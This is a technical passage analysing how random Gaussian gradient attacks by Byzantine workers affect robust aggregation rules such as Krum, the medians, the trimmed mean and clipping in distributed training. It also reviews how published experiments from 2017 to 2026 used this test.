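where $Q^*$ is the lowest possible loss. The last term does not shrink with more training. With $\sigma = 200$, $\gamma = 0.1$ and $L = 1$ it is about 8.6 million, so the bound guarantees nothing. Reducing it to 0.01 takes a learning rate of about $10^{-10}$. At that rate, a ten-class classifier that starts from random guessing (a loss of about 2.3) would need more than five trillion rounds to bring the first term down to 0.01 as well. These are upper bounds and not predictions, but averaging clearly has no chance at any practical fixed learning rate.

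Plain averaging can still converge in two situations. The first is when $\sigma$ is close to $s$, so that $N$ is about as large as it would be without an attack. The second is when the learning rates shrink so that $\sum \gamma_t$ is infinite but $\sum \gamma_t^2$ is finite, as with $\gamma_t = 1/t$. The total damage from the noise is then finite, while the potential for progress is not, so the gradient gets arbitrarily close to zero for any fixed $\sigma$, given enough time. Blanchard and colleagues impose the same two conditions on the learning rate in their proof for Krum. A tester who combines a moderate $\sigma$ with a decaying learning rate may therefore see plain averaging recover even if the code has no bug.

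### Rules that measure distances

Krum and its relatives compare whole vectors by their distance. Three expected squared distances determine most of what they do:

| Pair of vectors | Expected squared distance | With s = 0.01, σ = 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Two honest | 2ds² | 20 |
| One honest, one random | d(s² + σ²) + ‖g‖² | 4 billion |
| Two random | 2dσ² | 8 billion |

In high dimensions, the actual distances stay close to these values. If the coordinates are independent and Gaussian, the squared distance between two honest vectors has a relative standard deviation of $\sqrt{2/d}$, or about 0.4% in the running example. Large random vectors are far from the honest ones and even farther from one another, so they can't form a cluster that a rule might treat as the honest group.

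Krum scores each vector by the sum of its squared distances to its $n-q-2$ nearest neighbours and returns the vector with the lowest score. In the running example, $n-q-2$ is 12. There are 13 other honest vectors near each honest vector, so its 12 nearest neighbours are all honest and its score is about $24ds^2$, or 240 with the numbers in the table. A random vector's score is about 48 billion. Krum therefore returns an honest vector in every round, but the update is only about as accurate as one worker's gradient, with a variance of $ds^2$.

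Multi-Krum reduces this variance by averaging $m$ vectors. In their March 2017 paper, Blanchard and colleagues choose these vectors by running Krum, removing the winner and repeating until they have $m$ vectors. Their proof sketch requires $n - m > 2q + 2$, which limits $m$ to 5 in the running example. The version now commonly used computes the scores once and averages the $m$ vectors with the lowest scores. Against large noise with $m = n - q = 14$, this version returns the average of the 14 honest vectors, which is the best result any filter can achieve.

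Minimum diameter averaging gets the same result by brute force. It compares every group of $n-q$ vectors, picks the one whose two most distant members are closest together, and averages that group. With 6 Byzantine workers among 20, there are 38,760 groups, and the number grows exponentially with more workers.

### How small noise defeats Krum

Krum relies on Byzantine vectors being far from all other vectors. But random vectors with a small $\sigma$ are all close to zero, and therefore close to one another, while sampling noise keeps the honest vectors apart.

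In the running example, the 12 nearest neighbours of such a random vector are the other 5 random vectors and 7 honest ones. Its expected score is

$$5 \cdot 2d\sigma^2 + 7\left(d(s^2 + \sigma^2) + \lVert g \rVert^2\right) = 17d\sigma^2 + 7ds^2 + 7\lVert g \rVert^2$$

An honest vector with 12 honest neighbours scores $24ds^2$. The random vector has the lower score when

$$\sigma^2 + \frac{7}{17} \cdot \frac{\lVert g \rVert^2}{d} < s^2$$

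If $\sigma^2 + \lVert g \rVert^2/d$ is below $s^2$, the nearest neighbours of an honest vector include the six random ones, and its score drops to $18ds^2 + 6d\sigma^2 + 6\lVert g \rVert^2$. The random vector still has the lower score, so the condition holds here too. For other numbers of workers, the fraction 7/17 becomes $(n-2q-1)/(n-3)$.

Krum can select a random vector only if the gradient is shorter than about $1.56\,s\sqrt{d}$. When the gradient is as long as the noise in it, Krum selects a random vector for any $\sigma$ below $0.77s$. When the gradient is half as long as the noise, this limit rises to $0.95s$. Early in training, the gradient may be long enough for Krum to work normally. Once it shrinks below the threshold, Krum returns a vector near zero and the model hardly moves. The gradient and the spread then stay the same, so the next round has the same outcome and training stalls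 permanently, which would look like an ordinary plateau on a plot of the accuracy.

The attacker doesn't have to know $s$ to exploit this, because $\sigma = 0$ always satisfies the first part of the condition. Six crashed workers have the same effect without any attacker, because the server replaces missing vectors with zeros. The rule selects even a single zero vector among 20 once the gradient is shorter than $s\sqrt{d}$.

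Krum is more vulnerable when the attackers share a single draw. The condition becomes $\sigma^2 + \lVert g \rVert^2/d < \frac{17}{7}s^2$, so Krum can select the noise even when its spread is somewhat larger than that of the honest gradients.

*Fall of Empires* describes a similar weakness under inner product manipulation. When Byzantine workers send a small negative multiple of the honest mean, Krum selects one of their vectors because those vectors are so close together. That attack slowly pushes the model in the wrong direction, whereas small random vectors stop it from learning.

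Larger batches lower the point at which Krum stalls, because they reduce $s$. Three changes to the method also help.

Multi-Krum with $m = 14$ selects all six random vectors and eight honest ones, so the update keeps $8/14$, or 57%, of the gradient. Training continues, although plain averaging would have kept 70%.

*Fixing by Mixing* (Allouah, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) proposes nearest neighbour mixing as a step before aggregation. This step replaces every vector with the average of its $n-q$ nearest vectors, including itself. With large noise, all 14 honest vectors become the honest average, which Krum then returns. With very small noise, every mixed vector is the average of eight honest gradients and six random ones, so Krum's output keeps 57% of the gradient whichever vector it selects.

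In *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy By Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022), each honest worker sends its momentum, a running average of its gradients $m_t = \beta m_{t-1} + (1-\beta) g_t$, instead of its latest gradient. If the true gradient changes slowly, this divides the spread of the honest workers' vectors by $\sqrt{(1+\beta)/(1-\beta)}$, which is about 4.4 for $\beta = 0.9$. Krum then stalls at a gradient length of about $0.36\,s\sqrt{d}$ instead of $1.56\,s\sqrt{d}$, where $s$ is still the spread of single gradients.

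### The medoid and the geometric median

The medoid minimises the total distance to all the other vectors, including the most remote ones, which Krum ignores. It is therefore not Byzantine-resilient. Blanchard and colleagues point out, for a version with squared distances, that some attackers can send remote vectors that shift the centre of the whole group, and another attacker can then send that centre. Random gradient attackers do not coordinate in this way. If six of 20 vectors are large and random, an honest vector has six very long distances in its total and a random one has nineteen, so the medoid returns an honest vector. The medoid is more fragile than Krum when the random vectors are close to zero. With six zero vectors among the 20, it stalls once the gradient is shorter than $2.1\,s\sqrt{d}$.

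The geometric median also minimises the total distance, but it can be any point in space:

$$F(v_1, \dots, v_n) = \underset{v}{\arg\min} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert v - v_i \rVert$$

Each vector exerts a pull of the same strength on this point, regardless of how far away it is. A random vector with $\sigma = 200$ therefore does no more harm than one with $\sigma = 2$, provided both are far outside the honest group. The random directions are also almost perpendicular, so six pulls combine to a strength of about $\sqrt{6}$ instead of 6. Balanced against the pull of the 14 honest vectors, this displaces the result by about

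$$s\sqrt{d}\,\sqrt{\frac{q}{(n-q)^2 - q}} \approx 0.18\, s\sqrt{d}$$

from the honest average, which itself has an error of $0.27\,s\sqrt{d}$. The combined error is roughly that of an average over ten honest workers. If the six attackers share a draw, their pulls add up fully and the displacement rises to about $0.47\,s\sqrt{d}$.

With six zero vectors, the geometric median is exactly zero whenever the unit vectors pointing from zero towards the honest vectors sum to a vector of length 6 or less. This happens when the gradient is shorter than about $0.37\,s\sqrt{d}$. The geometric median can therefore stall too, but considerably later in training than Krum.

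The geometric median has no closed-form expression, so implementations must approximate it. The error bound that Xie and colleagues use contains an extra term for an inexact solution. This term is proportional to the total distance from the vectors to their median, which grows with $\sigma$. A tolerance that works well without an attack may therefore be too loose at $\sigma = 200$.

### Coordinate-wise rules

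The coordinate-wise median takes the median of the $n$ values in each of the $d$ coordinates. The coordinate-wise trimmed mean drops the $k$ largest and $k$ smallest values in each coordinate and averages the rest. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) gives the standard analysis of both.

When $\sigma$ is large, almost every random value lies outside the range of the honest values, above or below it with equal probability. In the running example, the six random values split three against three in 31% of the coordinates, and the median then equals the median of the honest values. In another 47%, they split four against two, which shifts the median by one place in the sorted list of honest values. All six land on the same side in only 3% of the coordinates, which shifts it by three places. Xie and colleagues prove that the median can't leave the range of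 the honest values as long as these form the majority.

The shifts are as likely to go up as down, so they add variance but no bias. For Gaussian sampling noise, the variance of the median is about $0.15s^2$ per coordinate, roughly that of an average over six or seven honest workers. About a third of this variance comes from the attack and the rest from the median's inefficiency. An attacker who pushed all the Byzantine values to the same side would bias the median.

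With an even number of workers there are two middle values, and the usual definition of the median averages them. PyTorch's `median` function returns the lower one instead. With 20 honest workers, this biases every coordinate downward by about $0.06s$, even without an attack. The bias is small, but it accumulates over rounds because it always has the same sign.

The trimmed mean with $k = 6$ also has a variance of about $0.15s^2$. It removes all six large values wherever they fall, and six honest values too. With $k = 5$, one random value remains in the 3% of coordinates (roughly 3,000 of 100,000) where all six fall on the same side. At $\sigma = 200$, that value shifts the trimmed mean in those coordinates by about 4 on average. Underestimating the number of Byzantine workers by one is therefore enough to ruin training.

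In each coordinate, mean-around-median averages the $n-q$ values closest to the median, and Phocas averages the $n-q$ closest to the trimmed mean. In the running example, both rules keep the 14 honest values and drop the six random ones in almost every coordinate, which gives the honest average. With $s = 0.01$ and $\sigma = 200$, about 40 of the 600,000 random values happen to fall within the honest range, where they do no harm.

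Small noise affects the coordinate-wise rules gradually. Suppose six workers send zeros and the true gradient in a coordinate is much smaller than $s$. The zeros fall in the middle of the honest values, and the median is exactly zero in 82% of such coordinates. In the rest, it has the correct sign often enough that the expected update is 12% of the gradient. With the trimmed mean and $k = 6$, the expected update is 33% of the gradient. The model keeps learning at a fraction of the normal speed, and a higher learning rate can recover some of the lost speed.

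### Clipping

Norm clipping shortens any vector longer than a limit $C$ to length $C$ without changing its direction, and the server then averages as usual. A large random vector therefore ends up with length $C$ whatever $\sigma$ was. Its cosine with the gradient is typically about $1/\sqrt{d}$, or 0.003 in the running example, so it moves the average almost no distance along or against the gradient. Together, the six clipped vectors add noise of length $C\sqrt{6}/20$, about $0.12C$.

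If $C$ equals the typical length of an honest gradient, clipping shortens the random vectors to that length. Late in training, when an honest vector consists mostly of noise, the result is the same as plain averaging at $\sigma = s$. The server neutralises the attack without identifying any attackers or knowing $q$. However, it has to choose $C$, and a limit far above the honest length lets through too much noise, while one far below it slows learning.

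Centred clipping subtracts an initial guess at the honest average from each vector and clips the difference. Farhadkhani and colleagues regard its requirements as impractical, because the server must know the variance of the gradients and have an initial guess with a known error bound. They add that the existing proof covers only a Byzantine share below 1/9.7, or at most two of 20 workers.

Comparative gradient elimination discards the $q$ longest vectors, so it removes large Gaussian noise completely. However, Allouah and colleagues note that it doesn't guarantee convergence, even when all workers draw from the same data.

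### The rules compared

The table shows the effect of large and near-zero noise with 6 Byzantine workers among 20. The middle column gives the variance of the update under large noise, in units of $ds^2$, the variance of one honest gradient. The last column shows how much of the gradient remains in the expected update when the noise is close to zero and the gradient is much shorter than $s\sqrt{d}$.

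| Rule | Variance, large noise | Gradient kept, tiny noise |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.035 + 0.015σ²/s² | 70% |
| Average after clipping at the honest length | 0.05 | 70% |
| Multi-Krum (m = 14) | 0.07 | 57% |
| Mean-around-median | 0.07 | just under 20% |
| Geometric median | 0.10 | 0% |
| Median | 0.15 | 12% |
| Trimmed mean (k = 6) | 0.15 | 33% |
| Krum | 1 | 0% |
| Medoid | 1 | 0% |

With large noise, the first two rules also shrink the gradient to 70% of its full length, while the others preserve its length on average. Every rule in the table except plain averaging passes the usual test at $\sigma = 200$. The differences in the middle column mainly affect how fast the model learns, and a lower learning rate or a larger batch can hide them.

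### What (α, f)-Byzantine resilience guarantees

The calculations so far concern one attack. A formal guarantee has to cover every vector a Byzantine worker could send. The first such definition for this setting, by Blanchard and colleagues, is $(\alpha, f)$-Byzantine resilience, where $f$ is their symbol for $q$ and $\alpha$ is an angle of at least 0° but below 90°. Let $G$ be a random honest gradient with expected value $g$. A rule $F$ is $(\alpha, f)$-Byzantine resilient if, for any $f$ Byzantine vectors, including vectors that depend on the honest ones:

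1. $\langle \mathbb{E}[F],\, g \rangle \ge (1 - \sin\alpha)\,\lVert g \rVert^2 > 0$;
2. for $r = 2, 3, 4$, a linear combination of products of the moments of $\lVert G \rVert$, with total order $r$, bounds $\mathbb{E}\lVert F \rVert^r$ from above.

The first condition requires the expected update to point roughly in the direction of the gradient. The second limits the size of the update, so that a rule can't be right on average but far off in each round.

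The random gradient attack can break either condition, depending on the aggregation rule. Under plain averaging, the first condition holds with $\sin\alpha = q/n$, because the expected update is a positive multiple of $g$. The second fails, because the variance of the update grows with $\sigma^2$ and no fixed combination of honest moments can bound it for every $\sigma$. When Krum returns a zero vector, the second condition holds because the update has size zero, but the first fails because the inner product of the update with $g$ is also zero.

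Krum's stall doesn't contradict the theorem about Krum, which requires $2f + 2 < n$ and honest noise that is small compared with the gradient:

$$\eta(n, f)\,\sqrt{d}\, s < \lVert g \rVert, \qquad \eta^2(n,f) = 2\left(n - f + \frac{f(n-f-2) + f^2(n-f-1)}{n-2f-2}\right)$$

The proof shows that the expected output lies within a distance $\eta\sqrt{d}\,s$ of $g$, and $\sin\alpha$ is the ratio of that distance to $\lVert g \rVert$. In the running example, the guarantee stops applying when the gradient's length falls below $14.4\,s\sqrt{d}$, but Krum starts to select small noise only below $1.56\,s\sqrt{d}$. Between these two lengths, Krum withstands random gradients of any size, although the theorem doesn't cover this range.

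Blanchard and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Their convergence result, which also requires some regularity conditions on the loss, guarantees only that training reaches a region where the gradient's norm is at most about $\eta\sqrt{d}\,s$. Xie and colleagues prove the same type of guarantee for other rules. In the running example, $\eta$ is 3.7 for the median, 11.8 for mean-around-median and 13.1 for the geometric median. These three rules tolerate up to 9 Byzantine workers among 20, one more than Krum.

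Real training may not often meet such a noise requirement, especially near convergence, as *Fall of Empires* points out. In experiments in *Fast Machine Learning with Byzantine Workers and Servers* (2019), with a quarter of the workers Byzantine, batches of up to 256 examples were too small to satisfy the corresponding condition for minimum diameter averaging. Farhadkhani and colleagues conclude that assumptions of this type are "often violated in practice". Their alternative combines a robust rule with momentum on the workers and requires only a smooth loss and unbiased gradients of bounded variance. In their proof, a longer run uses a smaller learning rate and a momentum coefficient closer to 1. This brings the honest vectors closer together, which removes the gap that an attacker can exploit with small noise.

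The guarantees also allow much larger errors than the random gradient attack causes. *Phocas* states them as bounds on the expected squared error of the update. With 6 Byzantine workers among 20, the bounds are $444ds^2$ for Krum and $3.1ds^2$ for the trimmed mean, while the actual errors under large random noise are about $ds^2$ and $0.15ds^2$. Some of the gap may come from loose proofs, and the rest reflects the greater damage a deliberate attack can do.

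### The 2026 proof for Multi-Krum

In 2017, Blanchard and colleagues left open whether the version of Multi-Krum that computes the scores only once is resilient. Practitioners adopted it anyway because it worked better than Krum. In February 2026, Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues published a proof of its resilience in *Byzantine Machine Learning* (not the 2023 survey of the same name).

They use a newer guarantee from Allouah and colleagues, $(f, \kappa)$-robustness, which requires the ratio $\rho$ to be at most $\kappa$ for any set of vectors. Here $\rho$ is the update's squared distance from the honest average, divided by the scatter of the honest vectors. Unlike Krum's original theorem, this definition places no condition on the gradient's length. Allouah and colleagues show that if the workers compute exact gradients on their own data, the gradient's squared length falls to at most $4\kappa$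 times the variance between workers, plus a term that vanishes with more rounds.

Bareilles and colleagues define $\kappa^*$ as the smallest $\kappa$ that works for a given rule. For Multi-Krum with $m$ selected vectors, they prove

$$\kappa^*_m \le \frac{n-f}{n-2f}\, \min\left\{ (\sqrt{2}+1)^2,\ \left(\frac{\sqrt{n-2f} + \sqrt{2f}}{\sqrt{m}} + \frac{f}{m}\right)^2 \right\}$$

for any $m$ up to $n-f$, provided that fewer than half of the workers are Byzantine. The proof starts from the fact that the selected vectors have the lowest scores, so their average score can't exceed that of the honest vectors, which is at most twice the honest variance. Any group of $n-f$ neighbours also shares at least $n-2f$ members with the honest group. A selected Byzantine vector must therefore be close to some honest ones, and this limits how far it can pull the average.

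The theorem gives the following ranges for $\kappa^*$:

| Workers (Byzantine) | Krum | Multi-Krum, m = n − f |
|---|---|---|
| 20 (6) | 1.8 to 10.2 | 3 to 7.8 |
| 100 (10) | 1.2 to 6.6 | 0.5 to 2.6 |

Multi-Krum has the smaller upper bound in both cases, but the ranges overlap, so the theorem proves that Multi-Krum is robust but not that its worst case is better than Krum's. In the running example, six zero vectors can push Krum's $\rho$ to about 2.5, above the lower bound of 1.8 in the table. Large Gaussian noise produces a $\rho$ of only about 1 for Krum and 0 for Multi-Krum, so the standard test stays far below the theorem's limits.

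The scores in the 2026 paper use one more neighbour than those in the original definition, but this barely matters here, since the fraction in the small-noise condition only changes from 7/17 to 4/9. The claim to a first proof holds only for the stricter, variance-based guarantee, because Farhadkhani and colleagues had already covered a variant of Multi-Krum in 2022 under a weaker criterion. That criterion compares the error with the largest distance between two honest vectors, which one unusual honest gradient can make large even if the others are close together.

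## Reading the results of published tests

In most published tests with random gradients, plain averaging fails and every robust rule works. How much readers can conclude about the robust rules from this depends on the control runs, the size of the noise and how the same rules perform under other attacks. The 2018 experiments by Xie and colleagues are the most useful example, because they include attack-free runs and three other attacks on the same networks.

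### Seven rules under the same noise

In these experiments, 6 of 20 workers send noise with a standard deviation of 200. The MNIST network has two hidden layers of 128 units, for a total of 118,282 parameters. The CIFAR-10 network has five convolutional layers according to the text but four according to the appendix. Xie and colleagues compared plain averaging with the medoid, Krum, Multi-Krum, the geometric median, the coordinate-wise median and mean-around-median. They call the gaps between the robust rules "tiny", but they published accuracy curves without a table of final accuracies, so readers can't compare the rules much more precisely than that.

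Averaging failed under the noise. The geometric median and mean-around-median learned as if there were no Byzantine workers, Multi-Krum and the coordinate-wise median were slightly slower, and Krum and the medoid were the slowest. The CIFAR-10 results were similar.

The defences finished in almost the same order in the attack-free runs. Again, the geometric median and mean-around-median matched plain averaging, the coordinate-wise median was slightly slower, and Krum and the medoid came last. Only Multi-Krum changed place, from level with averaging to slightly behind it. The differences between the robust rules under attack therefore mostly reflect how well they use honest gradients rather than how well they resist attack.

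The order also agrees with the variances calculated earlier for large noise. Multi-Krum fits too. Xie and colleagues used the version that runs Krum repeatedly, which can select at most five vectors here. An average of five has a variance of $0.2ds^2$, close to the coordinate-wise median's $0.15ds^2$. In further attack-free runs, the gaps between the rules narrowed as the batch size grew, as expected if sampling noise caused them.

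The amount of data behind each curve is another reason for caution. Over 500 rounds with batches of 32, a rule that returns one worker's gradient uses 16,000 examples, about a quarter of one pass through MNIST. An attack-free average over 20 workers uses 320,000 examples, or more than five passes. If the gap between their curves is still tiny, the task is too easy to separate the rules. CIFAR-10 is the better test in this respect because even Krum, which returns one worker's gradient, makes about ten passes through the data in 4,000 rounds with batches of 128.

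The experiment shows that, in this setup, six vectors of very large noise ruin averaging but the six robust rules still work. It uses only one noise scale, and the paper doesn't report the spread of the honest gradients, so the result doesn't show what happens when the noise is close in size to the honest gradients.

### The same rules under an omniscient attack

For their omniscient attack, Xie and colleagues had each of the six Byzantine workers send the negative sum of all the correct gradients, multiplied by $10^{20}$. The networks, the number of workers and the training settings stayed the same. The same three researchers repeated both attacks in *Phocas* with the trimmed mean and the Phocas rule, so the table includes those two as well.

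| Rule | No attack | Gaussian noise, σ = 200 | Omniscient attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | reference | fails | fails |
| Medoid | slowest, with Krum | slowest, with Krum | fails |
| Krum | slowest, with the medoid | slowest, with the medoid | slower, same final accuracy |
| Multi-Krum | same as average | slightly slower | small gap |
| Geometric median | same as average | as if no attack | bad solution |
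| Coordinate-wise median | slightly slower | slightly slower | bad solution |
| Mean-around-median | same as average | as if no attack | as if no attack |
| Trimmed mean | – | slightly slower | bad solution |
| Phocas | – | as if no attack | as if no attack |

A rule's speed in the Gaussian test was a poor guide to whether it would withstand the stronger, omniscient attack. Krum was among the slowest rules under Gaussian noise but still reached full accuracy under the omniscient attack. The geometric median was among the best under noise, but the omniscient attack led it to a bad solution.

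The coordinate-wise median shows how this happens. All six Byzantine values fall on the same side of the honest ones in only about 3% of coordinates under Gaussian noise, but in every coordinate under the omniscient attack, which always puts them on the side opposite to the honest average. The median then falls between the fourth and fifth of the 14 honest values, counted from that side, which is about $0.56s$ from the honest average if the sampling noise is Gaussian.

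When the true gradient in a coordinate is much smaller than $s$, the expected update is about −0.67 times the gradient, so training moves uphill. It moves downhill again only when the gradient exceeds roughly half of $s$. The model therefore settles where the gradient is still substantial, which fits the description "bad solution".

The trimmed mean has the same problem. Trimming six values from each end discards the six Byzantine values and the six honest values at the opposite end, which leaves a bias of about $0.65s$. The six Byzantine vectors all pull the geometric median in the same direction, and the update reverses once the gradient is shorter than about $0.4\,s\sqrt{d}$. Mean-around-median starts from the same displaced median but then averages the 14 values closest to it, which are exactly the honest ones. Phocas recovers in the same way.

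None of these failures contradicts the guarantees for the two medians, which apply only when the gradient is large compared with the sampling noise. But they show that this restriction can matter in an ordinary MNIST experiment.

The paper is slightly inconsistent about the coordinate-wise median. According to the results section, it converged to a bad solution, but the discussion mentions only that larger variances slowed it down. Xie and colleagues recommend this rule for most applications because it takes little computation, needs no estimate of $q$ and has a worst case that is "hard to implement in reality". The last reason is a judgement about likely attackers, which the omniscient experiment neither supports nor refutes.

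Two other attacks in the paper corrupt scattered numbers instead of whole vectors. One flips bits in a single worker's value in each of the first 1,000 coordinates. The other, called "gambler", multiplies values arriving at one of 20 servers by $-10^{20}$, each with a probability of 0.05%. Only the coordinate-wise median and mean-around-median kept working under both. Of the six robust rules that passed the Gaussian test, mean-around-median was the only one to pass all four attacks. It still crashed under the gambler attack when the assumed number of Byzantine values was too low, for example $q = 2$.

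### Was the medoid really unprotected?

A rule with no guarantee can pass the Gaussian noise test, but the medoid's success is weaker evidence of this than it seems.

Xie and colleagues cite Blanchard and colleagues for the medoid's lack of resilience, but that argument concerns the version with *squared* distances. Suppose that 14 honest vectors lie close together, five Byzantine workers send the same vector at a large distance $D$ from them, and a sixth sends the mean of the other 19. This mean is $0.26D$ from the honest group. The sum of its squared distances to the other vectors is about $3.7D^2$, compared with about $5.1D^2$ for an honest vector. The rule therefore picks the mean, which the attackers can move as far from the honest group as they like by increasing $D$.

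The medoid in the 2018 experiments uses plain distances, and the same trick fails against it. The centre's total distance is about $7.4D$, and an honest vector's is about $5.3D$. In fact, no attack by a minority can move this medoid arbitrarily far. Let $m$ be the vector it selects, $h$ any honest vector and $H$ the set of honest workers. Since $m$ has the smallest total distance, the triangle inequality gives

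$$(n - 2q)\,\lVert m - h \rVert \le 2 \sum_{i \in H} \lVert h - v_i \rVert$$

With 6 Byzantine workers among 20, the selected vector is therefore at most about $4.6\,s\sqrt{d}$ from a typical honest one. This bound is loose, but it gives the same kind of protection as the geometric median.

The version with squared distances lacks protection, yet it would pass the Gaussian test. An honest vector's squared distances to the six random vectors add up to about $6d\sigma^2$, while a random vector's total is about $24d\sigma^2$, so the rule would return an honest vector every time. A rule can therefore pass the Gaussian test without having any guarantee, although this follows from arithmetic and not from the published curves.

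The medoid's failure under the omniscient attack still needs explaining. The six Byzantine vectors are identical and far from the honest ones, so an honest vector's total distance includes six long distances, while a Byzantine vector's includes fourteen. The medoid should therefore have returned an honest vector and done about as well as Krum.

Numerical overflow is a likely cause. Computing a distance requires squaring numbers near $10^{20}$, and the result exceeds the largest 32-bit floating-point number, about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$. Every worker's total distance then becomes infinite, and the choice among workers depends on how the code breaks ties. Krum avoids this problem because an honest vector's score includes only its 12 nearest neighbours, all of them honest. Xie and colleagues don't discuss overflow, so this explanation is a guess, but a rerun with a multiplier of 1,000 instead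 of $10^{20}$ would settle whether it is correct.

### Other early experiments

In the first Krum experiments, Blanchard and colleagues made 33% of the workers Byzantine. A replication with 20 workers has to use 6 or 7 Byzantine workers, because a third of 20 is not a whole number. Averaging broke down, while Krum kept learning. The experimenters chose the noise to break averaging, so its failure was a condition of the test. One reviewer of their paper wrote that Krum worked much better than training without it as the number of Byzantine workers grew.

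*Phocas* confirmed the pattern, with averaging as the only failure, but a repetition by the same team adds no independent check.

*RSA*, a later paper, tested 4 or 8 Byzantine workers among 20 and raised $\sigma$ to 10,000. The test with 8 is harder for the aggregation rules, since 8 is the most that Krum's guarantee allows. The larger $\sigma$ makes little difference to them, because a vector 50 times farther away is no harder to discard.

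The tests of Byrd-SAGA, a 2020 method that combines the geometric median with a technique for reducing sampling noise, used 50 honest workers and 20 Byzantine workers, whose noise had a variance of 30 around the honest average. Under large noise, the geometric median's error is proportional to the spread of the honest gradients, so a method that reduces this spread should do better than the geometric median alone. An advantage in this test is therefore evidence that the honest gradients are more accurate, not that the method is better at rejecting the attackers' noise.

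*Tolerating Adversarial Attacks and Byzantine Faults in Distributed Machine Learning* tested its method, ParSGD, on CIFAR-10 with 20, 22 or 24 Byzantine workers among 50. A defence could pass the test with 24 even if its guarantee no longer held. Krum's condition $2q + 2 < n$ just fails in that case, yet Krum would still return an honest vector against large noise, because each honest worker has 25 honest neighbours and the score uses only 24. Random gradients can't expose the loss of the guarantee because they never form a group.

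These tests also differ greatly in how much they disrupt plain averaging. The table gives the standard deviation of the noise in each coordinate of the average, $\sigma\sqrt{q}/n$, before the server multiplies by the learning rate.

| Experiment | Workers (Byzantine) | σ | Noise in the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Krum experiments | 20 (6 or 7) | 200 | 24 or 26 |
| Xie and colleagues; *Phocas* | 20 (6) | 200 | 24 |
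| *RSA* | 20 (4 or 8) | 10,000 | 1,000 or 1,400 |
| Byrd-SAGA | 70 (20) | 5.5 | 0.35 |
| ParSGD on CIFAR-10 | 50 (20 to 24) | 14 | 1.3 to 1.4 |
| *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* | 41 (1) | 1 | 0.02 |

The values span almost five orders of magnitude. Averaging was practically certain to fail in *RSA*, but its failure was doubtful in the last row.

### Two papers from 2026 that still use the attack

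*From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* includes Gaussian noise in a sweep over attacks and defences. One Byzantine client joins 40 honest ones, and they train a regularised logistic regression on MNIST with class proportions that differ from client to client. The sweep covers three optimisation methods and four aggregation rules:

- the trimmed mean;
- Krum;
- a Huber estimator, which is closely related to centred clipping;
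- a covariance-agnostic filter, a rule from high-dimensional statistics.

The main text says that a line search sets the scale of the attacks. According to the appendix, however, this applies only to A Little Is Enough and inner product manipulation, while the Gaussian noise has a fixed standard deviation of 1.

The paper presents the Gaussian results only as a plot and gives no numbers for them in the text. Its one general comment on the sweep is that the covariance-agnostic filter reached a lower final error than the other rules but followed a very unstable path.

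The plot doesn't include plain averaging, so it has no baseline that should fail. A rough calculation suggests that the noise would have raised averaging's loss without making training fail, so a robust rule that does well in this test has withstood only a mild disturbance. The model has about 7,840 weights, and one noise vector of standard deviation 1 adds noise of length 2.2 to an average of 41 vectors. For a small constant learning rate $\gamma$, noise of squared length $N$ keeps the loss about $\gamma N/4$ above its minimum. With $\gamma = 0.1$, the excess is about 0.12, while a ten-class classifier starts from a loss of about 2.3.

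The paper's tables of final error all use the A Little Is Enough attack. With ordinary gradient descent, the Huber estimator and data that the paper classes as highly heterogeneous, 4.6% of the initial excess loss remained when there was one attacker among 41 clients. This rose to 87% when one client in nine was an attacker, and with one in five the model ended up worse than it started. The paper gives no comparable results for Gaussian noise, so it doesn't show how the damage from random gradients grows with the number of attackers.

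*Byzantine-Robust Distributed Sparse Softmax Regression*, from November 2026, tests the trimmed mean and the coordinate-wise median on a problem with 50 features and 30,000 simulated observations. Either 10% or 20% of the machines are Byzantine. They send Gaussian noise, a reversed gradient multiplied by five, or a gradient with its first ten coordinates multiplied by −10. The two rules have similar errors, which fall quickly and then level off, with some fluctuation when each machine has little data.

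The text discusses the three attacks as a group and doesn't give a separate result for Gaussian noise. The plots compare the two robust rules with a model fitted to all the data at once, but not with plain averaging. The results show that neither rule broke down in the simulations, but not that the noise was strong enough to make any rule fail.

The same paper does include averaging in an experiment on Connect-4, a dataset of 67,557 board positions with three possible outcomes. Two of the ten machines are Byzantine.

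| Method | Accuracy | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| One machine's starting model | 66.8% | 0.2 |
| Average | 26.8% | 11.6 |
| Trimmed mean | 75.1% | 0.2 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 75.1% | 0.2 |
| All data on one machine | 74.5% | 0.02 |

Always predicting the most common outcome would score about 66%, so averaging did far worse than no learning at all. The robust rules would clearly pass if the paper named the attack, but it mentions only "one attack construction", so these can't be treated as results for the random gradient attack. The failure of averaging doesn't identify the attack either, because reversed gradients would have had the same effect. For example, if two of ten machines send −5 times the gradient, the average becomes −0.2 times the gradient.

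The robust rules were also about 0.6 percentage points more accurate than the model fitted to all the data. That model's accuracy evidently isn't an upper limit, so a defence that matches it may still lose some accuracy.

### Papers that leave it out

Other recent papers don't use random gradients. In *Byzantine-Robust Optimization under (L_0, L_1)-Smoothness*, Bolatov, Horváth and colleagues (2026) test a method that gives every update the same length before applying the learning rate. On MNIST they use 20 workers, 3 of them Byzantine, and four attacks: sign flipping, label flipping, mimic and A Little Is Enough. They say that these attacks represent different threat models and follow common setups in earlier studies in which workers hold different data, but they give no reason for omitting Gaussian noise.

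In *Accelerating Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning with Compressed Communication* (2026), Li, Liu and Yi make 8 of 20 workers Byzantine. The attacks are sign flipping, label flipping, inner product manipulation and A Little Is Enough. They don't explain why they chose these four in their account of the experiments.

These two papers show that new methods can be published without this test, so a missing Gaussian result is not evidence that a method would fail it. Two papers are too few to show how common the omission is.

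### What a given result means

The table lists the outcomes a tester or reader is most likely to see. "Large" noise here means at least ten times the honest spread.

| Result | Most likely reading | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging survives | The noise was too weak to test anything. | Whether 200 was a variance, whether the server rescaled the vectors, and whether the learning rate was tiny or shrinking |
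| The paper shows no run with averaging | Nobody can tell whether the attack did harm. | The size of $\gamma\sigma\sqrt{q}/n$ compared with a typical weight |
| A robust rule fails under large noise | The server assumed too small a $q$, or the code has a bug. | The true $q$, overflow in the distances, and which workers' vectors reach the update |
| A robust rule stalls under small noise | This is the small-noise case, in which some rules select vectors close to zero. | The gradient's length compared with $s\sqrt{d}$, and a rerun with larger batches or momentum |
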